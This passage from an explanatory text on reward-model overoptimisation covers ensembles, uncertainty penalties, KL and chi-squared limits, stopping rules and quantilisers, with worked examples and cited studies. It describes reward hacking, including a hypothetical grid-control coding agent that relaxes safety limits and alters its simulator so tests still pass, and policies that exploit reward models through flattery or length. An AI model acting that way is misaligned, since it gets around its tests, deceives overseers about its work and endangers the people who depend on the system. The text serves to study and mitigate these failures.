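In the same model, an imperfect proxy can also be useful. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts by choosing at random among the best policies available without any information. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that starting distribution, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better expected result than the starting distribution. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' law.

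For a very small λ, the change in expected true utility is approximately λ times the covariance between proxy value and true value across the starting policies, so even a crude proxy helps if that covariance is positive. As λ grows, the agent concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy values, where the proxy's errors matter most. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it gives neither a way to find it nor the size of the improvement.

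Limiting optimisation also limits what the agent can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues propose that agents keep learning people's preferences while they work. The designer could give feedback on the agent's actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and gather evidence about preferences from its surroundings. The designer would then not have to rank every alternative in advance, because questions could focus on outcomes that turn out to be attainable.

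Marklund and colleagues have no theorem for this proposal and leave the conditions under which it would work to future research. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds are a small-scale version of it, in which feedback on current outputs removed most but not all of the overoptimisation. That feedback came after the policy had produced the outputs, which is harmless when they are text in an experiment. Marklund and colleagues' example is a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for keeping the number of outages low. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Feedback after a blackout would come too late, so the agent would have to ask before changing the limits, and it would ask only if it was unsure whether people would object.

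## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An agent that asks for guidance when it is unsure needs a measure of its uncertainty, which a single reward model does not provide. A score of 7 looks the same whether the training data contained hundreds of similar comparisons or none. The usual remedy is an ensemble, which is several reward models trained with some variation, such as different random starting points. The models should give similar scores where the comparisons determine the answer, but they extrapolate differently where the comparisons leave it open. Disagreement can therefore flag outputs whose scores developers should not trust.

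### Three ways to combine the scores

If the k members of an ensemble give an output the scores R₁ to Rₖ, developers commonly combine them in one of three ways:

Mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k

Worst case: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ

Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose three formulas score an ordinary flat and the warehouse. Each formula was fitted to different choices by the couple, and only the third formula's data included an enormous barn that they turned down.

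| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Warehouse | 9, 9, 3 | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |

The mean still selects the warehouse, but the other two rules select the flat. The warehouse's scores have a variance of 8, so the penalty changes the choice only if λ is above 0.125. If all three formulas had given the warehouse a 9, every rule would have selected it.

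Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the more pessimistic scores but pays τ for each unit of KL divergence from the original weights. The opponent's best choice gives the output a combined score of

−τ log(average of exp(−R/τ))

When τ is very large, any change is penalised too heavily to help the opponent, so the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

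The scores 9, 9 and 3 are far from normally distributed, so the two versions differ more as τ shrinks. At τ = 10 both give the warehouse about 6.6. At τ = 1 the full formula gives 4.1 and the variance penalty gives 3. At τ = 0.5 the full formula gives 3.5 and the variance penalty gives −1, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the members could produce such a value. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the full formula. But a variance estimate from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

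The worst case and the variance penalty also need scores on a common scale. Since comparisons determine only the differences between scores, one member could score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than the others do and almost never supply the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

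### A test with noisy labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the three rules against a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

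They ran best-of-n with n up to 12,500. With clean labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules avoided overoptimisation and ended with scores up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean overoptimised, while the worst case and the variance penalty did not.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, using the worst case or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

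Disagreement among the ensemble members during training may explain why using their mean score did worse. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards outputs that only some members overrated. Four or five members were enough, since the fifth added little.

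The noise in this experiment favoured ensembles. Reversing labels at random weakens every preference without biasing the labels toward any particular kind of answer, so it increases estimation error but not approximation error. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring flattery, and every ensemble member learns these mistakes from the same labels.

### Members from different pretraining runs

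All the members of such an ensemble start from the same pretrained language model, which may limit how much they can disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, a language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times as a reward model, which produced 25 reward models per size.

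On held-out comparisons, these reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of many answers. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases, and two from different runs did so in 40%.

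Each model also overrated its own choices. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Rescoring with a model from the same run therefore revealed only about half of the overestimate that a model from another run revealed.

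Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble selected summaries from sets of 64 candidates, and a larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preferences, compared them with ordinary outputs of the starting policy. When the ensemble averaged the scores of five 3-billion-parameter members, its selections won 90.0% of comparisons if the members had different pretraining and 87.3% if they shared it. A single reward model's selections won 85.3%.

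Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although the conservative rules did slightly better for summaries with the smallest reward models, whose scores were the least reliable. Coste and colleagues had found the conservative rules better with noisy labels. The results may differ partly because Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 candidates, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64.

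Under reinforcement learning, combining reward models with different pretraining delayed overoptimisation but did not always prevent it. With 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average summary score from −0.40 to −1.78 when the policy trained on a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it trained on the mean reward from five models with different pretraining.

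### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that the policies acquired during reinforcement learning, and found five that ensembles of separately pretrained members did not prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data.
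- Summaries trained on people's preferences doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied longer passages, and the longest passage shared with the source also doubled in length.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which removes one way of being wrong.

In each case the members agreed that the change was an improvement, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. The researchers attribute this to ensembles measuring uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimating it far from that boundary. A policy can move to a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

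The researchers asked PaLM 2, a separate Google language model that had not learned from the same preferences, to compare outputs. Its comparisons revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse. The fine-tuned T5 judge probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

We cannot infer a single cause from these five habits. The members had the same architecture, loss and comparisons, and their pretraining text came from the same collection. Using different seeds changes only what training does with the data, so the members could share approximation error, mistakes in the labels, and any estimation error from that particular set of comparisons.

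### Why every straight line chooses action 100

The hundred-action example isolates the approximation error. If every ensemble member fits a straight line to all 100 actions by least squares, they all get the same line, because there is only one solution. Their disagreement is zero for every action, including action 100, which they all overrate by about 88 points.

Ensemble members trained on different samples do disagree. Suppose that three lines have slopes of 0.73, 0.83 and 0.93 and cross at the average action, 50.5, where each gives a score of 47.5. Samples of 100 random draws would produce about this much variation. All three lines slope upwards, so their mean and their minimum also rise. The worst-case score is 81.4 for action 97 and 83.6 for action 100. Maximising either the mean or the worst case therefore still selects action 100, which is worth nothing.

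A variance penalty can change this because the lines fan out on either side of their crossing point. The variance of the three scores for action x is 0.0067 × (x − 50.5)², so the penalised score peaks at

x = 50.5 + 62/λ

or at action 100 if that is lower. With λ = 1, the penalised choice is still action 100. With λ = 1.3 it is action 98, which is also worthless, and with λ = 1.4 it is action 95, which is nearly the best available. Stronger penalties give up more than they need to, choosing action 82 at λ = 2 and action 63 at λ = 5.

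The penalty works here only because the bad actions happen to be far from the average. It lowers the scores of actions 3 and 98 by the same amount. If the last three actions had been the best and the labels had been noisy, the lines could have spread apart in the same way, and the penalty would have steered the choice away from those actions.

In real samples the lines would spread somewhat more at the top than at the bottom, because some samples contain more of the worthless actions than others. That extra spread is useful, but it disappears as the data grow, and the models in the ensemble agree more closely while still being wrong. With samples a hundred times larger, the variance is about a hundred times smaller, so λ has to be about 140 instead of 1.4 to select action 95.

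### What adding members can achieve

The same limit holds for language models trained with a KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models with bounded scores, drawn independently from one training process. As the number of members n grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals the true reward, but converges to a biased result if the average is biased.

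The average of any number of straight lines is another straight line, so averaging them does not reduce the approximation error of the class. An average of several neural networks, however, can be a function that no single network of that size could compute. An ensemble of networks may therefore also remove a little approximation error, but only where the members' mistakes differ.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the intermediate cases with a formula that statisticians have long used for correlated samples. Suppose J members have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

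σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

and the ensemble is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of members can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

If an ensemble's errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K). Here v is the variance of the ensemble's error, excluding any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, since that cannot affect the choice. For K = 100 and a standard deviation of 1 in each model's error, the limit is 3.0 points for a single model, 2.4 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.1 for infinitely many with the same correlation. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few models, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that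 four or five were enough.

### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores alone can detect an error that all of them share. Suppose every member scores flattering answers two points too high. The members would give the same scores, and disagree by the same amount, if flattering answers really were two points better and the members were right. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or an extra assumption about the errors.

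Researchers often measure an ensemble's errors by comparing its scores with those of one stronger judge, but the judge makes errors too. If the judge's errors are independent of the members' errors, they add to the error that the members appear to share. For example, if the members' shared error has variance 0.2 and the judge's error has variance 0.3, the measured shared variance is 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two judges. They calculate each member's error against each judge, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the judges' mistakes are independent of each other and of the members' mistakes, the judges' noise cancels and the result is 0.2. They suggest using different kinds of judges, such as a program that checks answers and a language model. Two similar language models could share mistakes with each other and with the ensemble, and a mistake that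 a judge shares with the members does not show up in the comparison.

### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring an answer with five separate reward models takes five times as much compute as scoring it with one, and pretraining the models separately requires far more. Developers can reduce the compute needed in several ways, but most of these also make the ensemble's members more similar.

Ensemble members can share a frozen network (the backbone) and differ only in a small final part (the head). *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of this design that uses the lowest score among its heads during PPO. If each head is a weighted sum of the backbone's features, the mean of the heads is another weighted sum of the same features. Averaging then makes the weights more stable but cannot express anything that a single head could not.

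Low-rank adapters let the ensemble members differ throughout the network, because each member adds its own small trainable correction to the frozen weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the matrix. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such ensembles vary only the fine-tuning, so they lack the diversity that separate pretraining provides.

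Weight averaging merges the ensemble's members into one network by averaging their parameters. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averaged six reward models this way as a comparison method. Scoring with the merged network takes no more compute than scoring with a single model, but Hahami and colleagues point out that merging leaves no disagreement to penalise. The merged network can also keep a bias that its members shared. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a weight-averaged reward model still scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones.

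A Bayesian last layer replaces the ensemble's members with a formula. It treats the weights w of the final layer as uncertain, with a normal distribution whose covariance matrix S comes from the training data. An answer with features φ has an average score of w̄·φ, where w̄ is the average of the weights, and a variance of φᵀSφ. The variance is small for combinations of features that the data covered well and large for others. The calculation takes one pass through the network and one multiplication by S, and Hahami and colleagues' penalty is exact here because the distribution is normal. But the calculation treats only the weights as uncertain and takes the features as given. If the features cannot express an exception, more data shrinks the variance but the error remains, as with the straight lines.

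*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists other ways to estimate uncertainty, including asking a language model how confident it is and using dropout, which scores the same answer repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout fails in the same way as ensembles because it does not measure how far an answer is from the training data, and they recommend methods that measure this distance.

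*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes this approach without an ensemble. Its penalty grows with the distance between an answer's features and those typical of the policy before reinforcement learning, measured relative to how much each combination of features normally varies. This can penalise an unusual answer even when five reward models would all have scored it highly. However, it also penalises answers that are unusual because they are very good, and it does little about flaws that were already common in the policy's answers before reinforcement learning.

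### Discounting rewards by uncertainty

Most of these methods subtract something from the score. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides it instead:

adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

Here μ is the average value that an ensemble predicts for an action, σ₁ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings. Singha set λ to 2 and α and β to 0.5. An action with a predicted value of 9 and standard deviations of 1 and 1 therefore gets a score of 9/3 = 3.

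Unlike subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, dividing by one keeps positive values positive, however uncertain they are. But division also brings negative values closer to zero, which rewards uncertainty. For example, an uncertain action worth −6 scores −2 when divided by 3, so it ranks above a certain action worth −3. Singha's proofs that the discount behaves sensibly assume that μ is not negative.

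In the main experiment, an agent moved around a grid containing a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave 4 points per visit but were bad according to the true reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while the agent with discounting visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. But the second agent's average reward was only 1.2. Walking straight to the goal takes 18 steps, each of which subtracts 0.1 points, and earns about 8.2, so this agent evidently seldom reached the goal.

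The simulated annotators also made the traps easier to detect. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 in trap states and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement marked the traps by design. A version without the annotators is a fairer test. On the smallest grid, it reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, compared with about 0 for the full method. An ensemble whose disagreement did not affect the agent's choices left trap visits at 14.8, so the discount itself made a difference. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true returns on this grid fell from 77.6 to 3.2, but the returns given for the discounted agent, 9.1 and −4.0, imply a gap of 13.1, which is still a large reduction.

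Singha then trained simulated two-legged walkers. Standard methods reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting flaws in the physics simulation. The discounted agent stayed near 110, about the level of a separate agent penalised for jerky movement. A low return is weaker evidence than a count of trap visits, because an agent can also score low by walking badly.

Training took two to three times the resources needed for a single model. The method also explicitly assumes that the reward's error is bounded by a function of the two kinds of uncertainty. This assumption fails when all ensemble members and annotators share the same error.

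### Several small models or one large one

Developers could spend the same computing on a larger reward model, which might reduce approximation error as well as estimation error. Eisenstein and colleagues did not set out to compare the two options, but their results allow it, because five models with 770 million parameters have 3.85 billion in total, somewhat more than one 3-billion-parameter model. These are the win rates under best-of-n, using the mean rule for the ensembles:

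| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One with 770 million parameters | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five with 770 million, same pretraining | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Five with 770 million, different pretraining | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One with 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The five separately pretrained models performed about as well as the single large one. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining was clearly worse than the large model on summaries and about equal to it on helpful answers. At the next size down, five separately pretrained models with 220 million parameters each had a 72.1% win rate on summaries, compared with 79.2% for one model with 770 million, even though the five had more parameters in total.

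With the weakest KL penalty for summaries, policies trained by reinforcement learning scored an average of 2.04 when the reward came from the five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, and 1.73 when it came from the single large model. On helpful answers, at the weakest penalty tested for both, the scores were nearly equal, at 2.29 with the five models and 2.32 with the large one. These figures do not compare the policies at equal KL divergence, and the T5 judge may share errors with either kind of reward model.

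For a developer who already has a large pretrained model, fine-tuning it five times takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, as Coste and colleagues point out. Their ensembles also improved on a single reward model at all three sizes, including 1.3 billion parameters, where the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

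## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

A developer who cannot improve the reward model can still optimise less against it. In the hundred-action example, best-of-5 with the flawed straight-line reward model did better than both a random draw and best-of-64, and Marklund and colleagues proved that in their model some limited amount of optimisation always helps. That amount is hard to find because the proxy score rises both before and after the true reward peaks.

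### The KL penalty

A KL penalty reduces the average reward by τ times the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales. This formula follows because moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the best policy, so r − τ log(π/π₀) must be the same for every output, where π and π₀ are the output's probabilities under the new and starting policies. The new policy can still produce anything the starting policy could, but if an output becomes a thousand times as likely, the penalty subtracts τ × log 1,000, or about 6.9τ, each time the policy produces it.

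Lowering τ strengthens the optimisation. As 1/τ grows, expected true utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and true utility across the current policy's outputs. Further optimisation therefore helps as long as the current policy's higher-reward outputs also tend to have higher true utility. On the hundred actions, expected true utility rises from 47.5 without optimisation to 67.7 at about τ = 14, then falls to 27.5 at τ = 2.

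### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a light tail if the chance of exceeding a value t falls at least as fast as some exponential curve as t grows, as it does in a normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the chance is 1/t³, the tail is heavy, and one value in a thousand exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 100. If the chance is exp(−t), the tail is light, and about one value in 22,000 exceeds 10 and practically none exceeds 100.

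In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on this difference. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. As in Gans's model, an independent error cancels out. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average gain in V is 1/τ with or without the error, so it rises from 2 at τ = 0.5 to 10 at τ = 0.1.

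With heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces such scores 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.15, which is less than that of best-of-2 sampling. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. That policy behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so if true utility is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. If the scores were normally distributed instead, producing scores above 1,000 standard deviations 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

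This result proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. Capping the reward would rule them out, but a cap can create a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to an enormous one.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found that the tail of the error determines whether overoptimisation is useless or harmful. But the tail reliably predicts the outcome only when the error is independent of true utility. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a heavy-tailed error that depends on true utility, making the tail thinner makes true utility fall faster.

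### Light-tailed errors that depend on true utility

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which even light tails and an average error of zero are not enough. True utility V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They model optimisation by keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

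At a threshold of 1, the average true utility of the kept outputs is 0.74. At a threshold of 4 it is 0.32, because a mediocre output with a lucky error is far more common than an output with a true utility of 4. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the mediocre outputs closest to 1 need the smallest error to pass. With either limit, average true utility no longer grows without bound. If the same error had applied to every output independently, the average would have kept rising by about 0.2 for each point of threshold.

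A blind spot is an error of this dependent kind, because it affects only one sort of output. For example, the straight line over the hundred actions is badly wrong only where true utility is 0.

To find out which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model as well. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

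These tests measured the tail of the reward, so they only suggest that the error is also light-tailed, and they covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. If the error is light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and true utility, which model insufficiency produces.

### Penalising large changes in probability

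KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, so it increases only slightly when a policy makes a very rare output common. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this measure. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

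true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

The guarantee holds wherever the errors are, and it works well on the hundred actions, where ρ is 0.83. For best-of-5 it guarantees a gain of 14.2 points of true utility, and the actual gain is 22.3. For best-of-16 it guarantees 0.7 points, and for larger n it guarantees no gain. The guaranteed gain is highest at n = 5, which happens to be the true optimum.

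However, the developer has to know ρ. If they estimate it by judging 50 random actions, they will miss all three worthless ones 22% of the time, and the proxy will then appear perfect. The rarer a blind spot is, the more labels it takes to detect its effect on ρ.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulated tasks. For agents that act over many steps, they applied the χ² penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. A penalty on individual actions can miss a slow drift. In their glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked like a small change, but it led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

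| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

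Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The χ² penalty did much better than the other for glucose control and slightly better for the language model. The results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward.

### Why true reward turns down during training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains overoptimisation geometrically. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. This makes each policy a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair, and the possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its pair, so every reward function has one fixed direction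 in which total reward increases steadily. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it meets a face, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward.

A two-dimensional example shows how further optimisation can reverse earlier gains. Suppose policies are points (x, y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2x + y ≤ 10. The proxy is x and the true reward is x + y, so their directions are 45° apart. Starting from (0, 4), training raises x until the policy reaches the boundary at (3, 4), and true reward rises from 4 to 7. Training then moves the policy along the boundary to (5, 0). The proxy keeps rising, but y falls by two units for each unit gained in x, so true reward falls to 5.

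When the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90°, true reward rises until the path meets its first face. Each later face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, which makes true reward more likely to fall. The smaller the angle, the more turns the policy can make without true reward falling.

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing in growing shares of another random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and is not an estimate for language models, whose proxies are not random mixtures.

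### A stopping rule and what it must know

Their stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

The rule follows from the angles. Along a path at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its steepest rate. A true reward whose direction is within θ of the proxy's can fall along that path only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently, if cos φ is less than sin θ. In the flat example, sin 45° is 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary but only 0.45 along it, which is below 0.71, so the rule stops training at the peak, (3, 4).

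The rule would also have stopped there if the true reward had been x − y, which is 45° from the proxy on the other side. That reward would have risen from −1 to 5 along the boundary. Since the rule uses only the angle, it has to stop as soon as any reward within that angle would fall.

In the experiments the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. In the four-fifths of cases where true reward would not have fallen, stopping early could only lose reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the rule may give no protection. Calculating the distance between policies also takes a lot of computation in large environments, so applying the rule to a language model would require approximations.

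### Choosing a stopping point in practice

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did, so a good stopping point may help as much as a good penalty. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which finds the setting at which more optimisation stops helping. It can choose n for best-of-n, or λ for soft best-of-n, which picks among n candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). For soft best-of-n, the average true reward peaks at the λ where the covariance between score and true reward among the chosen outputs reaches zero. HedgeTune's one-time calibration needs some true rewards, which could come from a judge that is too expensive to use on every output.

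In a controlled test where the proxy and true reward disagreed only on the highest-scoring 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four strengths of soft selection with 75 candidate actions. The improvement was modest, and no single strength was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

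Other methods monitor training for signs of reward hacking and need no true rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses its detector to decide when to stop training. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with GPT-4 as the judge, this worked better than a KL penalty. However, a detector can only react to the signs it measures, and a policy could exploit the reward model without producing them.

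The training loss is a poor signal of when to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026), which describes a system for platforms that run many RLHF jobs at once, reports that stopping when the loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimising runs and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs early. The system instead monitors a separate evaluation. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimising, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones.

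A separate evaluation is also a proxy, but it is safer as long as nobody trains on it. A developer who compares hundreds of stopping points and keeps the one with the best evaluation score is running a best-of-n search against the evaluation.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting optimisation with a quantiliser, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution could be the actions a person would be likely to take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor's main result is that if actions can cause hidden harm, the expected harm from the quantiliser is at most 1/q times that from the trusted distribution. This is because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

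Suppose an assistant handles a company's purchases, and one in 10,000 of the actions an employee might take has a hidden cost of £100,000, so the average hidden cost is £10. Suppose also that the visible benefits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £500.

| Picks at random from | Visible benefit above average | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
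| All actions | £0 | £10 | −£10 |
| Top 10% | £877 | £100 | £777 |
| Top 1% | £1,333 | £1,000 | £333 |
| Top 0.1% | £1,684 | £10,000 | −£8,316 |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible cost by ten but adds only a few hundred pounds of benefit. A safe setting does limit performance, because an assistant that picks from the top 10% will almost never choose the one plan in a million that is far better than the rest.

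Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely, but a quantiliser with the same limit achieves higher proxy scores. On average, best-of-10 returns an output at the 91st percentile, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 returns one at the 95th. *when to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains that no other method with this limit achieves a higher expected proxy score. However, quantilising by drawing 1,000 outputs and picking at random from the best 100 takes a hundred times as many samples as best-of-10.

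On the hundred actions, picking at random from the top 25 gives an expected true utility of 76.1, more than best-of-5 or the best KL penalty. The top 10 give 65.8, the top 5 give 38.6 and the top 3 give 0. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this pattern, in which optimising harder seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model's own outputs are the obvious candidate, but if 5% of them are flattering and the reward model overrates flattery, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could produce flattery half the time.

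*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with observed reward above a threshold and stays there. Its average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupted states shrinks. By contrast, a single corrupted state can be enough to trap an agent that seeks the highest observed reward. The result relies on good states greatly outnumbering corrupted ones above the threshold.

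### When quantilisers lose their guarantee

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* points out that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitating the trusted distribution exactly is safe. Rare disasters and triumphs might cancel out in ordinary behaviour, but a quantiliser could keep the disasters and discard the triumphs. If hidden harm has a known limit, however, maximising the proxy may be better.

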